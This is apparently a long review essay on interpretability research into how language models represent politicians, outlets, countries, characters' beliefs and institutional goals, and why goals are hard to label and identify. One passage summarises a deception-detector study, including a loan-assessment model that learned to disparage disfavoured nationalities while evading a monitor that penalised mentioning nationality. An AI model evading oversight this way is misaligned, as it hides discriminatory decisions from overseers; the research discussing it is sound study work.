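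This is the strongest evidence so far that models represent some property of people and organisations in a similar way. The probes can't have succeeded by picking up memorised lawmakers' scores, because the outlets have none. The model also can't be linking each name only to its own unrelated set of phrases. But conservative politicians and outlets tend to use the same vocabulary, and to be described with it, so the probes could be detecting that shared vocabulary. The other accounts could also explain the result, since the model might place Fox News on the right because of an editorial aim, the views of its journalists or viewers, or the politics of its owner.

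An outlet's slant is also different from its goal. One outlet may lean to the right because its owner wants to influence elections, and another because conservative articles sell. If their readers moved to the left, only the second would have a reason to follow. The prompts don't include such a change, and the probe would give both outlets the same score.

Kim and colleagues also steered the models along the directions their probes had found. The essays became more conservative as they steered more strongly to the right, with correlations of 0.61, 0.40 and 0.38 between steering strength and rated slant. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* tests whether directions of this kind also affect other political tasks, such as detecting bias. Nourji (2026) extends the probes to the European Parliament.

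Steering a model along a political direction can also make it cite organisations with matching views. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When steered left, the model continued "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" by citing a study from the Economic Policy Institute about the benefits for workers, and when steered right, it cited the Cato Institute on the cost to families.

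The effect was inconsistent. When Tam pushed the model to the right on repealing Obamacare, it warned of higher costs and listed medical charities that opposed the repeal. It also attributed invented statements to real people. Tam's experiment shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model represents an institution's goals. The model could pair the Cato Institute with arguments against the minimum wage just because the two often appear together.

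### What "France" refers to

Another problem with the studies of countries is that a country's name can refer to several things. "France borders Spain" is about a territory, "France is ageing" is about a population, "France recalled its ambassador" is about a government, and "France won on penalties" is about a team. Linguists call this metonymy, the use of one thing's name for something connected with it. Similarly, "Toyota" can mean a firm, a car or a share price.

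"France" can refer to a government, a football team or a territory. The government and the team can have different goals, and the territory has none. If researchers average activations over many sentences about France, the resulting direction may mix these meanings. Said and Shock's directions came from sentences about culture but still produced the right football teams, so they evidently carried more than one kind of information about a country.

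Later words can't affect the activation at an earlier one, so the activation at "France" is the same in "France borders Spain" and "France recalled its ambassador". A probe at that token could identify the country but couldn't tell whether the name refers to the territory or the government. Researchers would have to put the informative words before the name or read the activations at a later word.

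Most computational work on metonymy classifies words in text as literal or metonymic. The survey *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures (2024)* gives "Washington said" as an example and notes that such work often covers only locations or organisations. Even these are difficult to label. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution (2020)* discusses a sentence about aid "from Malaysia to Kosovo", in which "Malaysia" could mean the place or its government. It also notes that one standard dataset labels a place name used for a government as literal, while another labels it as metonymic. *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms* (Zhang and Gelernter, 2015) reports that the official annotators of one dataset disagreed about 15% of the time on whether a location word was literal.

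Language models have also made mistakes with metonymy. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed (2024)* gives an example in which Australia had beaten Canada at football, and a model took "Australia" to mean the country rather than its team. Current models may well do better, but a correct answer wouldn't show how they represent the difference. It seems to be an open question whether their activations separate the territory, the population, the government and the team. One could test this by training a probe on explicit phrases such as "the French government" and "the French team", then applying it to the activation after the verb in sentences that say only "France".

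This would be worth doing before looking for a country's goals. Otherwise, a probe trained on "France wants" might combine what the cabinet is trying to do with what voters tell pollsters, which the agent and population accounts are meant to separate.

### Why identity is easy to label

Researchers have made much more progress on identity than on goals partly because they can get the right answers from public records.

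| Study | What the probe predicts | Where the right answers come from | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Location | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 places |
| Buckmann and colleagues | Assets, profitability and similar figures | Public financial data | 1,986 firms |
| Kim and colleagues | Political position | Votes in Congress | 552 politicians |
| Kim and colleagues | Political slant | Analysts' ratings of articles | 400 news outlets |

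Institutional goals have no public record comparable to those for locations, company assets or analysts' ratings. Annotators can look up where Lagos is without interpreting a story, and two who check a company's assets should get the same number. The analysts' ratings involve more judgment, but people other than the researchers produced them, for another purpose.

Researchers also know where to look for information about a named firm or country. The last token of the name is easy to find in any sentence, and Ferrando and colleagues' work explains why the information tends to be there. It is harder to know where to look for a goal, because the text may not name it and the evidence for it may be spread over several paragraphs.

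There are enough named firms and countries to train a probe on some and test it on others. Buckmann and colleagues got accurate estimates with only a few dozen labelled examples, which left hundreds for testing. It is also easy to swap one name for another while keeping the rest of the sentence the same, as Elbouanani and colleagues did on a very large scale.

Even so, probes for simple facts can fail when the conditions change. Said and Shock trained a probe on English sentences to tell whether they were about a city, a language, a food or a landmark. At one middle layer, its accuracy on sentences about things it hadn't been trained on was 71% in Danish but only 26% in Yoruba, about what guessing would give (25%). The researchers could recognise this failure because they knew what each sentence was about. With a probe for goals, they would have trouble telling a failure from a correct but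 surprising answer. Registers list a food company's industry, but not whether it recalled its spinach to protect its customers or to keep its licence.

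## What probes show about the beliefs and goals of individual agents

Researchers who study individual people can partly avoid the labelling problem, because whoever writes a story decides what its characters believe. If Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and doesn't see a colleague swap it for almond milk, Noor still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. Much of what we know about how language models represent minds comes from short stories like this one. The evidence is better for beliefs than for goals, and none of it concerns institutions.

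### Why predicting text could teach a model about minds

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas argues that a model trained to predict text sometimes infers what the author and characters believe, want and intend, and that these inferences affect its predictions. He also suggests a way to tell an agent's beliefs from its desires. Beliefs are highly informative about what the agent has observed, while desires are independent of those observations but highly informative about its actions. By this standard, a positive listeria test should change a model's representation of what the spinach company believes, but not of what it wants.

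Andreas illustrates the argument with an encyclopedia written by an imaginary committee. A third of the members believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles, which were not labeled by author. A linear probe of the network's state at the fifth statement identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

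That is probably about as well as anyone could do. Suppose A and B are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will draw the first five statements from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and will then look like an author who believes only that set. Authors who believe both sets write a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 1/48 of the time, or 2%.

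When Andreas started the network in the average state for A authors, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network's articles contradicted one another, so it had no consistent view of its own. Neither did the committee, and predicting its encyclopedia required only a model of its members. A ministry whose officials each write their own press releases could be similar.

For real text, Andreas cites a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. His evidence about goals is weaker because it comes from an experiment that changed only the prompt and didn't examine the model's activations. Telling the model that a careful "Professor Smith" was answering the questions raised its share of truthful answers from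 about 38% to 58%. Andreas describes the representations in these studies as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

Models have since become much better at answering questions about what characters think. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest models match people on many theory-of-mind tests. As with the spinach recall, though, a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

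### What Noor believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) were among the first to look for characters' beliefs inside a language model. They gave Mistral-7B stories like the one about Noor, each followed by a statement about the world. The statement could be true or false, and the main character might or might not believe it.

| Story | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
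| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained two linear probes on the output of every attention head, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether the character believed it. The truth probes were accurate on many heads. The belief probes did no better than guessing on most heads, but they were right more than 80% of the time on a group of heads in the middle layers.

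Noor's belief matches the truth if she saw the swap and is the opposite of the truth if she didn't. A linear probe can't compute her belief from separate directions for "the statement is true" and "Noor saw it", so the model had probably already combined these two facts in the heads where the probe worked.

Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral. Without steering, it answered 95% of questions correctly when the character knew about the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it. Pushing the most informative attention heads towards "the character believes this, and it is false" raised accuracy to 66% when the character had missed the change, but lowered it to 85% when the character knew. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Steering in the same direction also raised accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do next,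 from 30% to 40%.

Steering worked less well on a second model, DeepSeek-7B. It raised the model's accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering seems mostly to have replaced errors about false beliefs with errors about true ones.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed 12 models using the same set of stories. Even in a model with 70 million parameters, a probe could decode whether a statement was true with 95% accuracy. The character's belief was harder to decode, with the best probes reaching about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. This accuracy generally rose with model size and with further training on instructions. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance, so the probes weren't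 just memorising examples.

The probes for characters' beliefs were also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Their accuracy fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from an unrelated story. It also generally fell when the prompt specified that the statement was about the end of the story, although the researchers had expected this to help. The accuracy of the probes for truth hardly fell, staying at around 95% or higher. This sensitivity in the belief probes is a concern for detecting what institutions believe, because a news report about a ministry usually contains many statements that have nothing to do with the ministry's beliefs. The models tested, Llama-2 and Pythia, are old, and newer ones may be less fragile.

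As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, steering helped. Bortoletto and colleagues' steering vector was the average difference in activations between right and wrong completions of the stories. With it, the chat version of Llama-2-13B got both versions right for 91% of stories, up from 47%. The same vector raised this share from 31% to 87% on a different task, where the model had to infer a belief from what the character did. That task is closer to what a model would have to do for a company that doesn't explain itself.

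### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can show that a belief is decodable, but not how the model computed it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that computation in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two restaurant workers each fill an opaque container, first Bob with beer and then Carla with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The researchers then ask the model what Carla believes her container holds.

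The researchers found that the model does this roughly as follows:

1. It marks the people and containers by their order in the story, so that Carla is "second person" and her container is "second container". These marks are at the corresponding words in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies both marks to the word "coffee", where it also stores a mark meaning "second drink" (layers 33 to 38).
3. At the end of the question, it has another copy of the marks for Carla and her container. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
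4. It uses "second drink" to find the right place in the story and retrieves the word "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. To test the last step, they wrote a second story with the people and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activation evidently encoded "first drink", which in the original story was beer.

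The model seems to use another lookback when a sentence in the story says that one person can see what the other does. It marks that sentence and later uses the mark to retrieve information about the person being watched. Because each story had only two people, Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what this information was.

This mechanism affects where researchers should look for an institution's beliefs and goals. In layers 34 to 52, a probe for "coffee" at the last token should fail, even though the model is about to answer correctly. The model also seems to assemble Carla's belief when the question requires it, instead of storing a finished summary at her name. If it treats companies the same way, the activation at "United Food Corp." may contain little information about the company's goals until the text requires a prediction.

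### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares beliefs with two things outside the mind that can also be out of date. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model's task is to identify where Alice would go to find the truck. In the matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the task is to identify where the photograph shows it.

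The third task used Python code instead of a story. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`. As with Alice and the photograph, the model has to select either the old value or the new one.

For each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on a matched prompt and measured how much this moved the model towards the other answer. The heads that mattered fell into two largely separate groups. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy differed from the current state of things, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer.

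The divergence heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph task and at 0.87 with those in the Python task. The researchers also steered 22 of these heads along directions taken from each task and measured how much this shifted the model's answer about a person's belief.

| Where the steering directions came from | Shift in answers about beliefs (logits) |
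|---|---|
| Photographs | +23.2 |
| Beliefs | +20.9 |
| Python code | +15.6 |
| The same directions, shuffled among heads | within ±1 |

Directions learned from photographs changed where the model expected Alice to go at least as much as directions learned from beliefs did. Belief directions transferred less well to questions about photographs and code. They had 68% of the effect of photograph directions on questions about photographs, and 36% of the effect of code directions on questions about code.

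A probe may be able to read what Noor believes even if the model doesn't represent Noor as having a mind. The model needs only a record of the old situation and a signal that the record is out of date, and it needs both for an outdated photograph as well. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues included photographs, so their probes may have been detecting a signal that isn't specific to minds. Jenkins and colleagues used the same stories about outdated photographs as a control when they located the theory-of-mind regions in people's brains. The heads that detect divergence in Qwen would be a poor equivalent of those regions, since these heads respond to photographs too.

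This doesn't show that language models lack representations of minds. Sahin and colleagues say that circuits specific to beliefs may exist alongside the general ones. They studied two models and three simple storylines, and they didn't test desires or intentions. A model could also represent beliefs with the same circuits it uses for photographs, because a belief is partly a record that can be out of date. Alice differs from the photograph in that she wants tacos and will act on her outdated belief by going to Elm Avenue.

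Beliefs are harder to distinguish from records in institutions than in individuals. A transport ministry's "belief" about which bridges are open may be only an entry in a register. If a bridge closes and nobody updates the register, a model could correctly predict that the ministry will send lorries across it by treating the ministry as it treats an outdated photograph. Success on false-belief stories about ministries would therefore be weak evidence for the agent account.

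### Inferring a goal from someone's moves

The best evidence that a model can infer someone else's goal without labels comes from simulated agents, not text. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) generated agents that had to visit coloured squares on a grid in a particular order, avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. They trained a transformer to predict each agent's next move and, to a lesser extent, what the agent would see next. The training data contained no rewards or information about which colours an agent was trying to reach.

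The researchers then froze the model and trained linear probes to read the agent's current subgoal from its activations. They knew the correct subgoals because they had built the agents. As an agent moved, the probe assigned more probability to the correct subgoal. Decoding improved up to the fourth of six layers and remained good until the last.

Kobayashi and colleagues next trained a small linear change to the activations for each subgoal, again without altering the model itself. By switching these changes on in the right order, they could make the model reach subgoals in new combinations and in longer sequences than it had seen in training. This worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could also detect the subgoal in later layers. They suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves. If the same is true of larger models, the layer where a probe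 detects a company's goal most accurately may not be the best layer for steering the model.

A second network learned to find useful changes without being given the subgoals. It switched from one change to another almost exactly when the agent's subgoal changed. Training the two networks together, instead of freezing the first, usually led the second to switch only once, at the very start. Learning to predict the moves had apparently already organised the first network around subgoals.

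These results come close to two of the conditions for a represented goal. The walls and squares were in different places each time, so reaching a given colour required different moves, yet the same change to the activations still worked. A habit such as "turn left" couldn't produce this result. But the researchers trained each change on labelled examples of skilful behaviour, so some of the skill may have come from that training. Every agent also pursued subgoals from a short list that the researchers knew in advance, and nobody has such a list for a ministry.

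### Desires and intentions in conversation

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) studied dialogues in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood. The researchers ran one copy of a language model on each dialogue, then transferred its activations at a single layer to a second copy, which had to output how much each person wanted each item. They repeated this for beliefs and intentions, and for dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another.

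The second copy correctly identified the first negotiator's desires in 41% of cases when given activations from layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, about the same as the model's 40% without the transfer. When given activations from layer 24, it was correct in only 2% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers, and results from a separate set of probes were consistent with this.

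This seems doubtful, because Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues found characters' beliefs mostly in the middle layers. Activations from layer 2 are still close to the words of the dialogue, and the second copy can use all its own layers to process them. It may have succeeded with layer 2 only because it received the text more or less intact. It may have failed with layer 24 because it couldn't use activations from so late in the network, even if they contained information about desires.

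In the negotiations, intentions were harder to decode than beliefs and desires, with accuracy for intentions in Llama-3-8B never exceeding about 18%. In the persuasion dialogues, however, accuracy for the intentions of the person being persuaded was 88%, higher than for that person's desires or beliefs. Li and colleagues describe intentions as consistently harder to decode, but the difficulty seems to depend on the dialogues and how people labelled them as much as on the kind of mental state.

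Finally, Li and colleagues trained the early layers of the first copy so that the second copy would give the correct answers. Accuracy for the first negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. Because this training used the correct labels, the result shows that a model can learn to represent desires more clearly, but it is little evidence of what the model represented before.

In another example, a model correctly identifies that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but then offers water. A probe could likewise decode an institutional goal that has little effect on the model's predictions.

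### The goal a model is given

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of goals, focused on a model's own task. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was shown whole mazes written out as text and had to reach a goal square in each, one move at a time.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the activations. A small neural network identified about 70% of the cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps usually placed the model and the goal square within two steps of their true positions, but they missed many walls. Map accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

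On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map decoded from its activations. Checking mistakes against decoded beliefs is useful for studying institutions, because a company acting on wrong information can look as if it has a different goal. However, a wrong move can also fit a blurred map by luck, and over all moves the decoded maps explained the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real mazes did.

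Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.49% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It was better at predicting five moves in a row before the reasoning (7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing) than after. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the longer route towards the next step. An accuracy of 66% is not especially high, since the model is almost certain of its move by the end of its reasoning.

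The causal evidence was weak. The probes read activations at the tokens that separate the prompt from the reply, but changing the activations in a single layer there didn't affect the model's moves. The researchers could change its moves only by replacing activations in all layers at once, at the tokens describing the maze or just before the answer.

In some mazes, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, though someone watching its moves might conclude that it wanted the key.

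This study can't show how a model represents someone else's goal, because reaching the square was GPT-OSS-20B's own task. Decoding the square's position also doesn't show that the model represents anyone's desire to reach it, since the model would need to represent that position even to describe the maze. The researchers could test this by showing the model another player's moves, asking it to predict the next one, and checking whether the same probes decode that player's destination.

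### What would carry these results over to institutions

To test for institutional beliefs, researchers would need stories in which an institution and its members have different information. For example, a laboratory might enter a positive listeria test in a spinach company's database while the chief executive is away. The model would have to track separately what the company has on file, what the chief executive thinks and what is true, all within one story, even when it contains irrelevant details. Prakash and colleagues' stories had only two people with one container each. Researchers would also need a version of each story about a database alone, with no company. If the model treated the company and the database the same way, this would show that it tracks records, but not that it represents the company as an agent.

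For goals, the text shouldn't state what the institution wants. If the text includes "the ministry wants lower food prices", the model could retrieve "lower food prices" for the ministry just as it retrieves "coffee" for Carla. The model should have to infer the goal from what the ministry does, as Kobayashi and colleagues' model did from its agents' moves. Their method could be adapted to groups fairly easily. Several players could take turns working through a team's list of colours, with some players replaced halfway through. A probe for the team's current goal should then give the same reading whoever is moving, even if each player privately prefers another colour.

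Even if probes worked on a grid, the researchers would still have to show that the probes also work on language models given news stories. That would mean showing that a probe detects the ministry's goal rather than the minister's, the reporter's or the model's own, and that changing the detected representation changes the policy the model predicts.

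## Why a goal is harder to identify than an identity

To train a probe for a ministry's goal, a researcher needs examples of ministries whose goals someone already knows. Public records supply such labels for identities but not for goals. An argument against goal probes starts from this difficulty:

1. A probe needs labelled examples.
2. To label an example with a goal, someone has to interpret behaviour.
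3. Many goals fit the same behaviour.
4. Different internal states can serve the same goal.
5. A probe that predicts the labels well may therefore have found something other than the goal.

The conclusion is correct as a warning. Whether it should stop anyone from building such a probe depends on how often the earlier steps hold and whether researchers can get around them.

### Labels and interpretation

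*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the labelling problem for a closely related property, strategic deception. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But the label "strategically deceptive" is a claim about what a system believes and is trying to achieve, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

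One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. They also discuss an AI model that assesses loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been planning to fool the monitor, or it could just have acquired a reflex.

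A company that apologises within a day of every accident may want to protect its reputation, or its press office may be following a crisis manual. An annotator who labels every such company "wants to protect its reputation" will sometimes be wrong. Means switching could reveal such mistakes, but only if some accident made an apology harmful to the company. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. If they move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old spot, they take this as evidence that the rat had a goal and not just a habit (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*).

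Researchers can avoid interpreting behaviour by inventing an institution and choosing its goal, or by simulating agents with known subgoals, as in the successful decoding experiment on a grid. But a probe trained on invented ministries still has to be tested on real ones, whose goals must be labelled by interpretation. A sparse autoencoder can find features without any labels, but someone then has to interpret what those features stand for. Arghal and colleagues, who probed a language model for its own goal in a maze, say that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

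### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the interpretation of behaviour into a calculation. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict it by assuming that it optimises that function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a single decision with n options, the measure is

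MEG(π) = max E_π[log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's actual behaviour, s is what it observes and d is what it does. The maximum is over a set of model policies π′, which contains the most random policy for each level of utility the agent could achieve. Because the set covers every level of competence, a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, unless one adds a minus sign for behaviour that is worse than random.

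Two goals that rank the options the same way can receive the same score. If everything that protects the spinach company's customers protects its licence to the same degree, this measure can't separate the two goals.

It can also make a goal look narrower than it is. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened an agent's target on a grid from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for its true goal fell, because more policies now did well at that goal, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if those were its whole goal. Similarly, a ministry that wants lower food prices by any means, but always cuts tariffs because that is quickest, will look as if its goal is low tariffs.

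The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. At one extreme, any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing the actions it performs. Dennett's lectern example shows the same problem, since an observer can predict the lectern's behavior by assuming it wants to stay where it is. The calculation also requires trying out other policies in the agent's environment. Nobody can do that with a real government, though a researcher can do something similar by giving a language model many versions of an invented story.

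### Two goals and one set of choices

Non-uniqueness has an exact form in reinforcement learning, where a reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, counting a reward one step later at only γ times its value, with γ below one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can change the reward in the following way without changing which policy is best:

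R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward an agent gets for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Any change to the rewards other than shaping or multiplying them all by the same positive number can make a different policy best in some environment.

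Suppose the spinach company's contaminated batch is in the shops. The company can wait or announce a recall, and once a recall is under way, the company can complete or abandon it. Completing the recall clears the shops and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 while a recall is under way and 0 otherwise. If the company's original reward is 10 for clearing the shops, shaping produces a goal that looks very different.

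| Step | Goal: clear the shops | Goal: look responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Announce a recall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Complete the recall | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Abandon the recall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

With the shaped reward, the company gains from announcing a recall, loses from publicly reversing course, and gets nothing for clean shelves. Yet it makes the same choices as without the shaping. The next table gives the total value of each choice, assuming the company chooses well afterwards.

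| Situation | Choice | Clear the shops | Look responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch in the shops | Announce | 9 | 9 |
| Batch in the shops | Wait | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Recall under way | Complete | 10 | 0 |
| Recall under way | Abandon | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Shaping lowers the value of every choice in a given situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so it changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that if an agent makes random mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often, its choices don't reveal whether its reward has been shaped. An agent that never makes mistakes is even less informative, since its choices show which option is best but not by how much.

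However, the rival goal has to be exactly right. If the company gained 9 from each announcement but lost nothing by abandoning a recall, its best policy would be to keep announcing and abandoning recalls for ever, which is worth about 47. Abel and Ho make the same point with a runner who enjoys beating yesterday's time but doesn't mind getting slower. The runner would do best to alternate between slow and fast days.

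### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Now suppose the company can also collect the batch overnight without telling anyone. If it wants to clear the shops, quiet removal is worth 10, which beats the 9 from a public recall. If it wants to look responsible, quiet removal is presumably worth nothing, and it will still announce a recall. Both goals fit everything the company had done so far, but they lead to different choices once it has this new option. Giving quiet removal a reward of 10 under the publicity goal would make the choices match again, but then it would hardly be a publicity goal.

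Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but lead to much the same behaviour. If two descriptions of a company's goal imply the same action in every possible circumstance, there is little reason to ask which one the model represents. The ambiguity matters when two goals fit the company's past behaviour but imply different future behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that when the effects of actions change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost anything about the affected actions, at least if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to.

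Varying the circumstances can remove much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer can't identify an agent's reward by watching it in one fixed environment, but can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a small number of experiments if allowed to choose how actions affect the environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, for agents that choose with a certain kind of randomness. These results apply to rewards that depend on the situation and the action but not on where the action leads, a restriction that stops a shaped reward from fitting equally well in both environments.

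These results are encouraging for anyone who can rewrite a story and have a language model predict what happens next, but a historian has only the circumstances that actually occurred.

### Institutions that choose badly

So far the agent has chosen well, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and limitations. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone doesn't identify the reward. Unlike the ambiguity in the recall example, this one can remain even if the observer watches the agent in many environments.

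A ministry that pays subsidies to farmers may want to help them and be reasonably competent. It may instead want to ruin them but always choose actions that do the opposite, or it may have no goal and follow a fixed list of actions. All three descriptions fit every subsidy it has ever paid.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of behavior doesn't rule out the sillier ones. A program for "wants nothing and follows this list" can be barely longer than the list itself, whereas a realistic description has to specify which biases the agent has and how strong they are. A ministry that wants the opposite of what it seems to want and gets everything backwards is about as complex as the sensible version, because the two descriptions differ by only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal takes assumptions about what people tend to want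 and how they tend to go wrong, which can't be learned from observation alone. People usually agree about one another's goals because they share such assumptions.

If three annotators all say the ministry wants to help farmers, their agreement is partly evidence about the annotators. People also have less settled views about how institutions go wrong than about how individuals do. "Follows a fixed list" is an absurd description of a person, but it is close to Allison's organisational process model, which many political scientists take seriously.

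The problem is less severe for a probe than for a political scientist, because the probe only has to detect the goal that the model attributes to the ministry, even if that attribution is wrong. A model trained on what people write has presumably learned many of their assumptions, so it is much more likely to represent a ministry that wants to help farmers than one that wants to ruin them and always fails. This is only a guess about what training produces, but it is testable.

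### When beliefs hide a goal

Knowing exactly what an agent wants may not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It knows precisely how well each treatment works for its usual patients, but then has to treat people who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

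Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs about how the disease works. Both match all observations of the usual patients, but their equations lead to opposite recommendations for the new ones.

| Share of patients who do well | Usual patients | New patients, first set of beliefs | New patients, second set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |

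From the AI's past behaviour, an observer can work out only that its expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 is between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. This doesn't settle which treatment the AI will choose. Observing it in more environments narrows the range, but the range widens if the observer is also unsure what the AI wants. If the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure says that a patient is well, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If its idea of health could be anything, the range is the whole scale.

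These results are about agents that maximise expected utility, and applying them to companies is a stretch. If anything, companies should be harder to predict. A company that leaves its spinach on sale may care more about money than about customers, or its managers may think the laboratory mixed up the samples. Arghal and colleagues also note that repeated failure may show only that an agent can't do better. A food agency that misses half its inspections may have too few inspectors. A label such as "doesn't care about food safety" can therefore be wrong even when the annotator has described the agency's conduct accurately.

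### Cheese, hunger and something yellow

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections are about what a goal is.

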